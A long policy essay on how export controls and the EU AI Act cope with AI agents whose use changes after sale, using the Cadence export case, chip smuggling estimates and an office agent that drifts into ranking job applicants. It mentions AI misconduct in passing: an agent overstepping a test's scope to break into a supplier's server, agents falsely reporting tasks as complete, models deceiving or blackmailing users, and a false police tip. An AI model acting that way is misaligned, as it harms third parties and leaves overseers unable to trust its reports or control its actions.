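Cadence, a Californian company, sells software and hardware for designing chips. In February 2015 the United States added China's National University of Defense Technology to the Entity List, which names organisations that need a licence to receive American goods. Cadence's Chinese subsidiary kept supplying the university until September 2020 under another name, Central South CAD Center. The Justice Department's *Plea Agreement* (2025) counts at least 56 illegal exports worth about $45.3 million.

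The customer's name was not on the list, so the case depended on what Cadence's staff knew. The evidence of their knowledge was unusually good. On the day of the listing, the company's export control officer emailed colleagues that sales to the university would now need a licence. Three months later, the head of sales in China told staff to write the university's name only in Chinese characters and to call the customer CSCC in English, because "the subject [was] too sensitive". Technicians installed hardware on the university's campus, which was a military site. Commissions that may have come from this customer made up almost half of one salesperson's pay in 2020.

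Cadence's own compliance staff uncovered the problem in mid-2020, when new rules on military buyers led them to review their Chinese customers. They found no public record of the customer, but found university email addresses in the company's files. BIS sent a subpoena in February 2021 and an is-informed notice about the customer that November, 14 months after Cadence had stopped selling to it.

Cadence also let the customer transfer its contracts to Phytium, a Chinese chip designer closely tied to the university. Phytium first signed an assurance that nobody from a listed organisation would use the tools. Within about two months, a Cadence employee told a colleague that Phytium and the old customer were "the same customer". A signed statement of end use is therefore useful only if the seller is willing to question it.

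In July 2025 Cadence agreed to plead guilty to conspiracy. The Justice Department's *Cadence Design Systems Agrees To Plead Guilty And Pay Over $140 Million* puts the net cost to the company at more than three times the value of the exports. A penalty of that size may well deter others. But it came ten years after the first illegal export, and prosecutors relied on messages people wrote while hiding something. When an office agent drifts into ranking applicants, nobody has decided to hide anything, so prosecutors would have no such messages to find.

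### Smuggled AI chips

AI chips are now the most important test of these controls. On 3 December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed smugglers were moving computers containing Nvidia chips (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). In his written evidence, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he said he believed that Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer "it believed was diverting or would divert" them to China. This assurance is narrow because it does not cover customers that Nvidia merely suspected, or chips that a customer's own customers diverted.

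*Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, estimates with 90% confidence that smugglers brought China computing power equal to between 290,000 and 1.6 million of Nvidia's H100 chips by the end of 2025. The median estimate is 660,000, or about a third of the country's total.

The figure blends two estimates. The first starts with the nearly 300,000 H100 equivalents that indictments and news reports allege were diverted, then adjusts down for false or exaggerated allegations and up for unnoticed smuggling. The second multiplies the number of sellers in China's grey market by the number of chips each sells in a year. The medians are about 530,000 and 700,000, respectively.

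Undetected smuggling can't be counted, so Epoch AI has to assume a detection rate. It assumes that about a quarter of smuggling is detected, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, and allows for a range of 10% to 80%. Halving the assumed rate would double the estimate based on allegations. The grey-market estimate gives that estimate some support, but it relies on what reporters learned from sellers who wanted customers to find them.

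According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China's customs records show $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia's show only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Smuggling would explain the difference, but the two customs services may also record the same goods differently.

Even a physical count of chips may not show whether any were diverted. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, according to reporting that Epoch AI cites, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. That doesn't prove the other 50,000 went to China, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, says he did not believe Megaspeed was diverting chips. McGuire (2026), in *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, writes that Nvidia reportedly put Megaspeed on an internal "do not sell" list in June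 2025, but that Megaspeed kept receiving chips from other Nvidia customers. Senators repeatedly asked Huang how many chips Megaspeed had received, but he did not give a number.

McGuire thinks the affair illustrates the risks of leaving export enforcement to private companies. The AI Act leaves companies even more of the enforcement work, and its inspectors would have less physical evidence to check. An inspector can spot a missing chip from the empty place in a rack, but an office agent that has ranked 42 applicants is still in place afterwards, summarising documents as before.

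### Logs and monitoring under the AI Act

The Act, as adopted in 2024, has several duties that could reveal a change of use.

| Article | Who must act | Duty for a high-risk system |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it logs events automatically |
| 19 and 26 | Provider and deployer | Keep the logs under their control, normally for at least six months |
| 26 | Deployer | Monitor the system using the provider's instructions, and report risks and serious incidents |
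| 72 | Provider | Collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life |
| 73 | Provider | Report serious incidents to the authorities, generally within 15 days of learning of them |

Under Article 12, logs should help identify situations that may result in a substantial modification. But an office agent whose supplier has properly excluded hiring is not high-risk, so the Act does not require anyone to log its actions. If the employer later becomes the provider by using the agent for hiring, the logging duty begins with that new use. Nobody had to keep the earlier evidence of how the agent came to be used for hiring, including who connected the mailbox and what the HR officer asked for.

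Many suppliers will log their agents' actions anyway, to fix faults or investigate security problems. Authorities can also demand documents under the EU's general rules on product inspection. But a supplier can't hand over a log it never kept, and data protection law discourages companies from storing personal data longer than they need to.

Logs also expire quickly compared with the length of an investigation. An American export case generally takes four or five years to investigate and close, and BIS had closed only seven of the 290 cases on Russia and Belarus that it opened during the two years under audit. In the Cadence case, prosecutors could still quote emails from 2015. If an applicant learns in December that software rejected her in May, the employer may already have lawfully deleted the log.

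Deployers may also miss a change of use because Article 26 tells them to follow the provider's instructions, which describe only the uses the provider planned for. If a provider sells its agent for any task, its instructions can hardly explain how to recognise problems in every listed use. The person best placed to notice a change may also welcome it. For example, if an agent starts ranking people for an HR officer, the officer may find the ranking useful.

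Post-market monitoring under Article 72 is the Act's nearest equivalent to an end-use check, but the supplier does the checking. The supplier is meant to use data from deployers and other sources to determine whether a high-risk system still meets the requirements. That data should reveal a drop in a hiring tool's accuracy. But if a general agent takes on a second listed use and does it well, the supplier may not notice unless it also looks at what customers are using the agent for.

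### Serious incidents

A change of use is not in itself a serious incident under the Act. The term covers only events that lead to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights. A ranking of job applicants that discriminated against women could involve such a breach, but someone would first have to notice the discrimination, which usually requires comparing many applicants. If the ranking was fair, there is no serious incident to report, even though the employer has been using an untested hiring system.

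The 15-day deadline also depends on when the company becomes aware of the incident. Anthropic told the Philadelphia police about Claude's false murder tip 81 days after the model sent it. Article 73 would not have shortened that delay even if the police force had been in the EU, because a system that fills in web forms is not high-risk.

### Correcting a wrong classification

Article 80 lets a national authority re-examine a system that its provider has classed as not high-risk. If the authority disagrees, the provider must bring the system into line by a deadline. A provider that fails to do so, or that misclassified the system to avoid the rules, faces a fine. Fines for breaching a provider's duties can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for smaller companies.

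As adopted in 2024, however, Article 80 covers systems that a provider has exempted under Article 6(3) because they perform only a minor task. A provider that says its office agent is not meant for hiring at all does not need that exemption, so on a literal reading the authority could not use Article 80 against it.

The authority could still use Article 79, which covers any AI system that presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. But it needs sufficient reason to think that there is such a risk, so it must already know something about what the agent is doing. The EU database will not help much, because inspectors will find only companies that acknowledged their systems were at least close to the high-risk list. A supplier that considers its agent to be outside the list altogether has nothing to register.

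Article 80 also lets the authority correct only classifications that were wrong. If the supplier clearly excluded hiring and backed the exclusion with technical limits, its classification was probably right on the day of sale, and the agent's later drift does not change that. The authority would then have to look for a company that changed the agent's purpose, and would face the difficulties that Article 25 presents.

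Intent is harder to prove here than it was in the Cadence case. A supplier might exclude hiring uses in its terms of service because it expects customers to ignore the exclusion, or because it sincerely wants no part in hiring. The terms would read the same either way. To prove intent, an authority would need internal messages, or sales data showing that the supplier had quietly marketed to HR departments.

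### National authorities and the AI Office

The July 2026 amendment gave the AI Office a larger role in enforcing these rules, which Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists among the amendment's main effects. The Office now has exclusive competence over certain AI systems, mainly those built by the same company or corporate group that developed the underlying general-purpose model. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* adds that the Office also has authority over AI systems that form part of very large online platforms and search engines, and has new investigatory powers. These provisions have applied since 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation introducing AI Office's exclusive competence*.

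CADE lists several exceptions, including AI in regulated products, certain high-risk systems in Annex III, and systems used in law enforcement, border management, financial institutions and the administration of justice. In these cases national authorities supervise instead, as the Slovenian regulator AKOS explains.

Two office agents that do the same work can therefore have different supervisors. Dots run on OpenAI's own models, so the AI Office would probably supervise them. A national authority would supervise an agent from a small supplier that uses another company's model.

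A change of use can also change which body supervises an agent. Suppose a model developer sells its own office agent to a police force, whose staff use it to summarise meetings. Officers then start asking it how reliable a witness statement is, and evaluating the reliability of evidence is a listed law-enforcement use. The agent now falls under an exception to the AI Office's supervision, so a national authority should take over. But neither body will know this until someone discovers the new use, and the officers have no obvious reason to report it.

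Splitting enforcement between the AI Office and national bodies is sensible because the AI Office can develop expertise in models that no small country could afford, while national bodies already know their own police forces, courts and banks. But the split makes a runtime shift harder to investigate, because the model company tends to have the logs while the employer has the explanation.

### Staff and readiness

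American figures show that such work needs a large staff. Kessler told the House committee that BIS's enforcement unit had 299 positions and asked for money to fund 669. He wanted to increase enforcement officials abroad from 25 to 65. A year earlier, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS FY2026 Congressional Budget Submission* (2025) put the average load at 26 cases and 19 leads per agent. The unfinished checks in China suggest that the agency is at least partly right about being overworked, though it has an interest in saying so when it asks for money.

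More staff would solve only part of the problem. The auditors attributed the forgotten checks mainly to poor supervision and to a computer system that could not alert anyone to overdue checks. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, also found that BIS had no long-term plan for the workforce it needs, although its funded positions had grown from 403 to 585.

European authorities have no comparable record yet, because the high-risk duties for hiring do not begin until December 2027. Member states had until August 2025 to designate their authorities. Article 70 requires member states to give them enough money and staff who understand AI, data protection and fundamental rights, and to report on those resources every two years. The next report is due in August 2027. If an authority found then that it was short of experts, it would have about four months to hire them before the duties begin.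 European authorities would also have far more companies to monitor than BIS does, since almost every employer recruits.

### Complaints, courts and whistleblowers

A regulator can rely partly on other people to discover a change of use. People who lose a job opportunity have a reason to complain, courts can order companies to produce documents, and employees see things that no inspector would. Evidence from chip smuggling lends this some support, since much of what Epoch AI knows about it comes from journalists. In 2024 the Wall Street Journal found more than 70 sellers of restricted chips through online marketplaces and spoke to 25 of them.

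Unlike smugglers, who have to advertise, an employer can rank applicants with an AI agent without publicizing it. Anyone with grounds to think that a company has broken the AI Act can complain to an authority under Article 85, but an applicant must first learn enough to have those grounds. Article 26 requires deployers to tell people when a listed high-risk system helps to make decisions about them, and Article 86 lets people affected by such a decision ask for an explanation. Both provisions apply only if the system is high-risk. If the employer thinks it has only an office agent, it will not send the notice that might have prompted a complaint.

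The GDPR offers a way around this because its right of access does not depend on the AI Act's tiers. A rejected applicant can ask the employer for a copy of her personal data, which should include any score or rank the agent gave her. This is probably her most useful tool, but she has to think of asking, and the employer has to find a list that the agent may have saved where staff don't normally look.

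Courts can help once someone brings them a suspicion. In the American case *Mobley v. Workday*, a rejected applicant sued a company whose software many employers use to screen candidates. A federal court allowed the case to continue in 2024. The applicant knew whose software was involved because he had applied through Workday's platform, but someone who emails a CV to an HR mailbox sees only the address and can't tell from it whether software is screening the CV, or whose.

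EU equality law eases an applicant's burden of proof, but only after she has established facts that suggest discrimination. In *Meister* (2012), the EU's Court of Justice held that a rejected applicant had no right to learn whether the employer had hired someone else, but that a refusal to disclose any information could count against the employer. This helps an applicant pressure the employer to answer, but an employer that sincerely believes no software ranked anyone may answer all her questions and still give her false information.

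Whistleblowers are the best hope of catching a company that knowingly breaks the rules, and Article 87 extends EU whistleblower protection to people who report breaches of the Act. But several Cadence employees knew who their customer was, some of them earned commission on the sales, and the sales continued for more than five years. An HR officer who likes the agent's ranking has a weaker incentive to stay quiet, because the ranking saves her an afternoon's reading, and she may not know there is anything to report.

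## Should the law regulate the model or the company instead of the use?

Use-based rules are hard to apply largely because someone has to find out what the use is. An HR officer may not know that the office agent has ranked anyone, and an authority is even less likely to know. Models and companies are easier to identify, since a model has a release date and a company has an address and accounts, so some writers would attach the law's duties to the model or the company instead. Others would regulate the software that directs an agent and connects it to its tools.

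The office agent that ranks applicants is one test case for these proposals. Another is an agent that tests a firm's network by trying to break in. Suppose it finds a password for a supplier's server, logs in and copies the files. The supplier never agreed to a test, so the agent has gone from security testing to attack. The case is realistic, since Claude Mythos 5 sometimes went beyond the intended scope of the UK AI Security Institute's test.

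### Keep to the use

Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) argue in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* that a general-purpose model has no single set of risks. It can write a children's story that may be unsuitable for children, draft a legal document with invented citations, or discriminate against job applicants. These uses share mostly technical properties, such as the model's size or the computing power used to train it. Such properties are poor guides to any of the harms, so rules for the model are broad but "shallow".

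Wang and colleagues also argue that technical definitions become outdated and encourage evasion. They cite EU legislation on genetically modified crops, which targeted one technique, recombinant DNA. Seed producers turned to chemicals and radiation, which cause random genetic changes and may be just as risky. Similarly, a developer could keep its model just below a limit on computing power. They conclude that the law should generally regulate applications and their consequences.

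*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) raises the most serious objection to regulating by use. Some dangerous tendencies, such as deceiving people, may form while a developer is training a model. Users can't detect or correct these tendencies, and may be harmed by them. For example, a model might blackmail its user, and it makes little sense to give that user the duty to prevent it.

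Wang and colleagues largely accept this. They allow technical rules when a rule about use would be impractical, when the risk is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology, and when the benefits outweigh the harms. They think catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons, can justify such rules. They still defend regulation by use as the normal approach, so the disagreement is about how many exceptions it needs.

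Use-based rules can also be expensive. Ball and Ramakrishnan discuss HB 1709, a Texas bill that legislators seriously considered until March 2025. It would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI that materially affected access to jobs or services. A business that advertised a vacancy on social media might have needed an assessment because an algorithm chose who saw the advertisement. This is a good argument against defining the covered uses so broadly, but legislators can write a narrower definition. The AI Act, for instance, exempts some preparatory tasks.

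### Regulate the model

The AI Act has had separate duties for general-purpose models since August 2025. As a guide, the European Commission counts a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text (Hacker and Holweg, 2026, *A pragmatic approach to regulating AI agents*). The provider of such a model must document it, comply with copyright rules and inform the companies that build on it.

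The law presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations. The model's provider must then also evaluate it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

The legislators reasoned that a dangerous ability in a model can pass into every product built on it, and that dealing with it once, in the model, is cheaper than dealing with it in each product. Caputo (2025) explains that regulators could decide which models to examine by tracking companies' computing resources and roughly predicting what a training run would produce. If all this is right, the law should place the strictest duties on the developers of the most capable models.

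A voluntary Code of Practice sets out how to meet these duties, and the law presumes that providers following it comply. Under the Code's method, as Gardhouse and colleagues describe it, every provider of a systemic-risk model must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. It must also look for other systemic risks. Tests must cover the model's use of tools, and the provider must leave a safety margin for what they might miss. If the risk is unacceptable, the provider must restrict or withhold the model.

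Computing power has become a worse measure of a model's capability. Ball and Ramakrishnan point to OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, which did better the longer it worked on a question. A much smaller version, o1-mini, beat many leading models at mathematics and coding, although its training almost certainly used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in a vetoed California bill. It is also unclear whether to count failed training runs or the computing power used to generate training data. A law could instead apply to models with dangerous capabilities, but developers would then have a reason not to look for those capabilities.

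The AI Act partly answers this objection because its threshold is only a presumption. A smaller model can still be classified as posing systemic risk if its capabilities match those of the most advanced models. But someone has to measure those capabilities, and Wang and colleagues argue that tests of general abilities often predict performance on real tasks poorly. Measuring capabilities also requires experts, who are scarce. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, the AI Office had 125 staff across all its functions in late 2025, while the experts who led the drafting of the Code wanted 200 to work on the Act.

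Still, a rough threshold is better than none, because a developer can at least find out whether it applies. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), an advocacy group, complains that the Trump administration regularly prevents releases of advanced models using criteria it has not specified.

### Regulate the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate the companies that develop the most advanced AI. They argue that many of the risks depend on how a company behaves as a whole. It might let a foreign government steal a training method, fail to vet an employee who sabotages its safety systems, or use a powerful model internally without releasing it. Rules based on the properties of a model would miss these risks. Leading companies also change more slowly than their models, and there are only about five to ten of them in the United States. Ball and Ramakrishnan would therefore use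 a company's characteristics to decide whether the law applies to it. Their sample text covers any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on general-purpose AI research and development.

They compare AI companies to banks. A failure inside a bank can make a safe financial product risky overnight, whereas a medicine that has left the factory doesn't normally become riskier because of something its maker does. A hosted agent is more like the financial product, since its supplier can change it at any time.

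This approach also avoids the question of when a changed system becomes a new one, which causes difficulty under the AI Act. A covered company would report at regular intervals any major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies it had found. Between these reports, it would also report major decisions, whether it called the result a new model or an update.

A company might try to avoid the law by dividing its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already know how to treat related companies as one, and that with so few companies involved, the division would be obvious. The objection that dangerous abilities may spread to smaller developers is harder to answer. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that the leading companies will still pose distinctive risks, which is a good reason to have such a law, but they admit that they have no very good answer for the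 other developers.

According to ARI, three American states have moved in this direction by enacting laws on safety frameworks for advanced AI. From 1 January 2027, New York's law requires advanced-model developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. California's law, in force since January 2026, also requires published frameworks but gives developers 15 days to report incidents.

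ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* objects that no existing law requires developers to have adequate safety practices. It says that each of the three leading developers has abandoned or worked around some of its own commitments in the past two years. This criticism concerns what the laws require, not whom they cover. Ball and Ramakrishnan leave open what the law should require, and their examples range from disclosure to inspections like those at nuclear power plants.

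### Regulate the layer that directs the agent

Other software usually sits between a model and its use. It divides a job into tasks, assigns them to different agents, stores what the agents have learned and connects them to tools, which engineers call orchestration. In their abstract, Hacker and Holweg call for a fundamental shift of oversight towards this layer. They are more cautious in the paper itself, where they set out a case for regulating "base agents", general-purpose agents that other companies build into their products, but decide against doing so for now.

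One argument for regulating the company that builds a base agent is that the software around the model controls which tools the agent can use and how far it can act alone, so it can create risks that the model does not have by itself. The model may be too small for the systemic-risk rules, and the eventual use may not be on the high-risk list. One base agent can also go into many products, so its builder could deal with a shared risk once. Hacker and Holweg infer that a new regime would give this builder duties like those of a model provider, adapted to agents. Their examples include a "person evaluator" that customers could use for hiring, university admissions and medical triage.

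Against this, they argue that most of the risk comes from the underlying model, which the law already covers, and that new duties would be costly for the many small companies that build agents on other companies' models. They see "no major urgency" for reform, but think the case for it will become stronger as agents depend less on any one model.

Their main objection is more convincing for a thin layer of software over one model than for an agent with access to a bank account, because the model's provider can't foresee every account that someone will connect. But it is not obvious who controls the software around the model either. Nugteren, in a policy brief for the Canadian research institute Mila, gives the example of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. It combines a model, an application and settings that the user controls, and different parties may be responsible for each. A law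 aimed at the company that wrote the application would not cover a user who gave the agent a dangerous permission.

### The trouble with regulating objects

Gardhouse and colleagues criticise the AI Act for being built around models and systems as discrete technical objects. The Act assumes that a particular object carries the risk and that a particular party can manage it. But an agent's risk depends on its surroundings, tools and permissions, all of which can change while the object stays the same.

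Their criticism applies to the high-risk rules as well as to the model rules. The high-risk tier depends on use, but the Act defines that use by what the provider intended, which makes it a property of the product. A law on orchestration could do the same if it treated the directing software as another product to assess before sale. Gardhouse and colleagues credit the California and New York laws with moving away from technical objects, but note that these laws may miss capable agents from smaller organisations.

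They would have regulators look at the settings in which agents work, and apply the contract, tort and financial law that already governs those settings. This is sensible, but legislators would still have to decide who must file reports and pay fines. With the office agent, the supplier and the employer can each say the other is responsible.

### Two agents under four kinds of rule

The table applies the four approaches to the two agents. The first three rows describe existing kinds of law, assuming the high-risk duties have begun, and the last describes a possible one.

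| What the law regulates | The office agent ranks applicants | The security agent attacks a supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Use | Covers hiring, if someone discovers the use | Usually outside the high-risk list |
| Model | Does not specifically cover unfair hiring | Covers cyber offence, for the most capable models |
| Company | Aims at severe risks from large developers | May require a report, if the developer is large |
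| Directing layer | Could limit evaluations of people | Could limit which computers the agent may enter |

Unfair hiring falls outside the model rules almost by definition. Gardhouse and colleagues explain that a systemic risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. Less advanced systems can also be biased. Amazon abandoned a recruitment tool that marked down CVs mentioning women's activities, and researchers have found that language models screening CVs disadvantaged candidates by gender and race. If the bias comes from the model, its developer may be best placed to correct it, so the model rules leave out a harm they could help reduce. The developer must still give companies that build on its model the information they need to comply with the Act, which arguably includes some information about bias.

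A law on large developers would do little more for the applicants, even if OpenAI supplied the agent, because such laws are meant to prevent catastrophes rather than unfair rankings. Regulating the directing layer could help if the supplier had to restrict evaluations of people. But the supplier would need to know which evaluations to restrict, and that again depends on how the agent is used.

The security agent is almost the opposite case. Hacker and Holweg point out that an agent that installs security updates on laptops worldwide fits none of the AI Act's high-risk categories, and an agent that tests an ordinary company's network probably doesn't either. Other laws can punish a break-in or compensate the supplier, but mostly after the attack. Wang and colleagues note that for biological weapons, regulators can also control the materials and laboratories an attacker needs. Regulators have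 fewer such controls over a cyberattack, since the agent may already have everything it needs.

The model rules apply earlier. A provider must test a systemic-risk model for cyber offence before releasing it, and can restrict who gets access. But Gardhouse and colleagues warn that common safeguards are better at blocking one harmful request than a long series of actions that each look harmless. Security testing is an extreme example, because trying a password is the same action in a test and in an attack. The difference is whether the computer's owner has agreed, which can't be determined by testing the model. A provider that blocked all such actions would stop the attack, but would also stop companies from using the model to find their own weaknesses.

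A large developer might have to report the attack if it counted as a critical safety incident, while a small company that built the same agent on a freely available model might have no such duty. The directing layer is the most promising place to prevent the attack, because that software could confine the agent to computers whose owners had agreed to the test. This safeguard would still depend on someone entering the right addresses.

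### Lists and catch-alls for AI

Export control regulates objects through its lists and uses through its catch-all provisions. Both can prevent the same harm, so a catch-all may still block the sale of an unlisted pump to a buyer who would use it to make nerve agent.

The AI Act's model rules cover catastrophic risks and its high-risk list covers uses such as hiring. Because they mostly deal with different harms, neither is much of a substitute for the other. If someone uses a small model to attack a supplier, the model may be below the threshold for the model rules and the use may not be on the list. The same gap exists in the United States when the developer is too small for the state laws to cover.

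A catch-all for AI could help close this gap. The provider of an otherwise exempt model or agent would take on duties once the provider knew that a customer was using it for one of a few grave purposes, such as attacking other people's computers. Small developers would have no extra duties until then. The catch-all would suit deliberate misuse better than the security agent's shift into attack, which might be over before anyone knew. It would be unnecessary for hiring, because the AI Act already lists that use and the difficulty is discovering it.

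### The cost of several layers

Combining approaches is expensive partly because each has its own definitions and paperwork. When a high-risk system contains a general-purpose model, the model's provider and the system's provider have separate sets of duties. Hacker and Holweg also want model providers to help customers who become providers by using an agent for high-risk work, since those customers can't document training they didn't do. The July amendment to the rules on written agreements with suppliers partly addressed this.

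Nannini and colleagues count at least nine legal instruments, including the AI Act, that a provider of agents in the EU has to plan for. Some of these laws reduce the need for new rules. Hacker and Holweg cite the Cyber Resilience Act, whose main duties for digital products begin in December 2027, as one reason not to create a separate regime for agents.

In the United States, the layers also differ from state to state. Curl and Rozenshtein (2026) report in *Mapping AI Policy* that state lawmakers introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150, on subjects from deepfakes to biased decisions. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that if states count computing power differently, the same model could be covered in one state and exempt in another. The federal government has tried to limit such differences. Koonin (2026) describes a December 2025 executive order that seeks to override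 state AI regulation and a legislative framework for Congress that followed in March.

Export control keeps some of these costs down because an exporter generally deals with the same authority whether the list or the catch-all applies. The AI Act divides supervision between the AI Office and national authorities, so a company with several products may have to deal with both. Large developers can afford specialists for this, but the supplier of a small office agent may have to pay a lawyer just to find out which laws apply to it.

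## What would a rule that follows the agent's use look like?

The AI Act sets an agent's risk tier mainly by what its supplier said before the first sale. If the use changes later, an authority has to find a company that changed the purpose, and there may not be one. A rule that followed the agent's use would start the duties at some event after the sale. A company that can act on the event would have to be able to see it, and early enough to protect the people affected. Purpose is hard to see, so most designs rely on something more visible, such as an action, a test result or a permission.

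### Triggers based on actions

Nannini and colleagues would have a provider make an inventory before it classifies its agent. The inventory lists every outside action the agent can take, the data it handles, the systems it connects to and the people whose rights it can affect. To find which laws may apply, the provider then checks whether each tool processes personal data, connects to a product such as a smart meter, publishes or moderates content on a platform, or operates in a regulated sector.

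For the office agent's email tool, the answers are the same whether the agent acknowledges applications or ranks them. Telling these uses apart requires a finer division, and Nannini and colleagues suggest one with four levels: domain, process, decision type and single action. Here, the domain would be employment, the process recruitment, the decision type shortlisting, and the action placing one candidate above another. Each action takes the risk label of its decision type. When the agent proposes an action, software combines this label with live information, such as the model's confidence, to decide whether a person must approve it first. For example, a credit score close to the cut-off would get more attention than one far above it.

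While an action awaits approval, the software would pause only the steps that depend on it. The office agent could keep sending acknowledgements while a ranking awaited the HR officer's approval.

This is meant for complying with the present Act. A legislator could turn it into a trigger by making the high-risk duties begin when an agent attempts an action of a listed decision type. The trigger would work for both reassignment and drift, because nobody would have to establish who wanted the ranking.

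The difficulty is recognising the action. An agent that writes a numbered list of names is shortlisting if they are applicants, but doing ordinary office work if they are dinner guests. A provider also can't check every combination of tools beforehand. As Nannini and colleagues point out, *k* tools used over *n* steps allow up to *k*ⁿ sequences, so ten tools and six steps allow up to a million. If the agent can find new tools while it runs, an inventory of its tools may be out of date within a day.

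The software also cannot rely on the agent's own account of what it did. Nannini and colleagues cite tests in which agents reported tasks as complete when the state of the system showed they were not. The software therefore has to keep its own record of what happened, in enough detail to reconstruct a decision. That level of detail conflicts with the duty under data protection law to keep no more personal data than necessary.

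### Limits declared in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already lets some medical devices, including software that reads scans, change within limits that the manufacturer declared before the sale. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan with its application, and if the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the planned changes without applying again. The plans are optional, and Congress gave them a legal basis in 2022.

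The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) divides a plan into three parts:

- a description of the planned modifications;
- a protocol for developing and testing them, with pass marks set in advance;
- an assessment of their benefits and risks, separately and together.

The FDA gives the example of an imaging system that highlights possible cancers and comes packaged with an imaging drug. The system's plan allows the manufacturer to make detection faster as long as accuracy stays above a set level. If retraining makes the software 20% faster and it performs as well as before, the manufacturer only has to document the change. To release a version for a different dose of the drug, the manufacturer has to apply again, because the plan did not mention doses.

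At least one product has changed in this way. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update to Fibresolve, which helps diagnose a scarring disease of the lungs. The new version had to meet the same targets for sensitivity and specificity as the original, and the developers compared the two versions' results for subgroups of patients.

The AI Act has a similar exception for planned learning after release. The FDA reviews the plan, but under the AI Act most providers of systems on the high-risk list assess their own products, so they would both write and approve the limits.

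A more serious problem for agents is that the planned changes must keep a device within its intended use. The FDA Law Blog finds some "wiggle room" in the final guidance, which allows certain changes to the conditions or patients a device is for, such as adding a specific claim for a subgroup of the patients already covered. That is a much smaller change than going from summarising documents to ranking applicants. The precedent supports letting a hiring tool improve within set limits, but it doesn't show how to let an office agent become a hiring tool.

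A supplier could still declare a few new uses in advance, along with the tests the agent must pass before each one. For example, it might let the agent rank job applicants only after its results for men and women, and for older and younger candidates, meet a set standard. The FDA advises manufacturers to declare only a limited number of specific changes that they can test. A declaration that covered "any task, for every team" would not follow that advice.

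Only 28 of the 168 devices authorised in 2024, or 16.7%, used the plans, according to *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025). The share may have grown since the FDA explained its final guidance in January 2025. In November 2024, an FDA official said the agency had not yet authorised any adaptive AI device (Healthcare Dive), so the precedent then covered updates by manufacturers rather than products that change by themselves. Prior approval also does not prevent function creep. Almarie and colleagues cite a review in which nearly a fifth of AI devices on the American market advertised capabilities beyond their authorised uses.

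The FDA is now considering how to regulate products with less definite limits. In August 2026 it published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, which does not propose any policy. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the agency asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before a product is sold in return for stronger monitoring afterwards. It also asks how manufacturers should detect changes that another company makes to the underlying model, and whether agents need additional oversight.

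Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) describes the discussion paper's proposed test of whether a device stays within its scope over a long conversation, including when a user tries to manipulate it. Refusing too much also counts as a failure. A similar test would suit office agents well. It would measure how often an agent slips into evaluating applicants and how often it wrongly refuses to schedule an interview. A supplier could then use both rates to support its exclusion of hiring. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies through FDA review, strongly favours moving effort from testing before sale to monitoring after it. That would be riskier in hiring, where a rejected applicant may never learn of a mistake that monitoring later finds.

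Declared limits also need a procedure for detecting when an agent has gone outside them. *Beyond Component Testing* (2026) finds that official documents on medical AI are fairly clear about the evidence they expect, such as records of changes, but much less specific about how an agent's developer should combine monitoring results and triggers for new tests into something a reviewer can check. Even changes within the limits can matter to users. If an update makes the agent summarise foreign degrees differently, the HR officer should know, though no new assessment is due. Ferrario and Hatherley would tell users only about changes above a threshold of importance, because notices about every update would overload people.

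### Guidance on which changes count

Schnurr makes six recommendations, mostly for guidance from the AI Office, so the EU could adopt much of his approach without amending the Act.

| Recommendation | What it could settle for the office agent |
|---|---|
| Define when a change affects compliance | Whether a new tool or data source requires a new assessment |
| Define how large a change of purpose must be | Whether an agent assessed for shop jobs can rank applicants for all jobs |
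| Address agents that have no assessed baseline | Who is responsible if staff gradually use it for hiring, or it starts by itself |
| Separate testing and internal use from sale | Whether trying a new version on some customers counts as releasing it |
| Clarify duties to cooperate and notify | Whether the company must tell the supplier about a new use |
| Align terms and enforcement across laws | Whether authorities in different countries reach the same answer |

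For the first of these, Schnurr proposes general criteria, a typology of changes, and lists of changes that do and do not count as substantial. EU guidance on medical software already combines such examples with a flowchart. He wants the AI Office to write for engineers as much as for lawyers. This is sensible because an engineer usually decides whether to add a tool. The lists for office agents might include a new calendar connection among the changes that do not count and a function that scores people among those that do.

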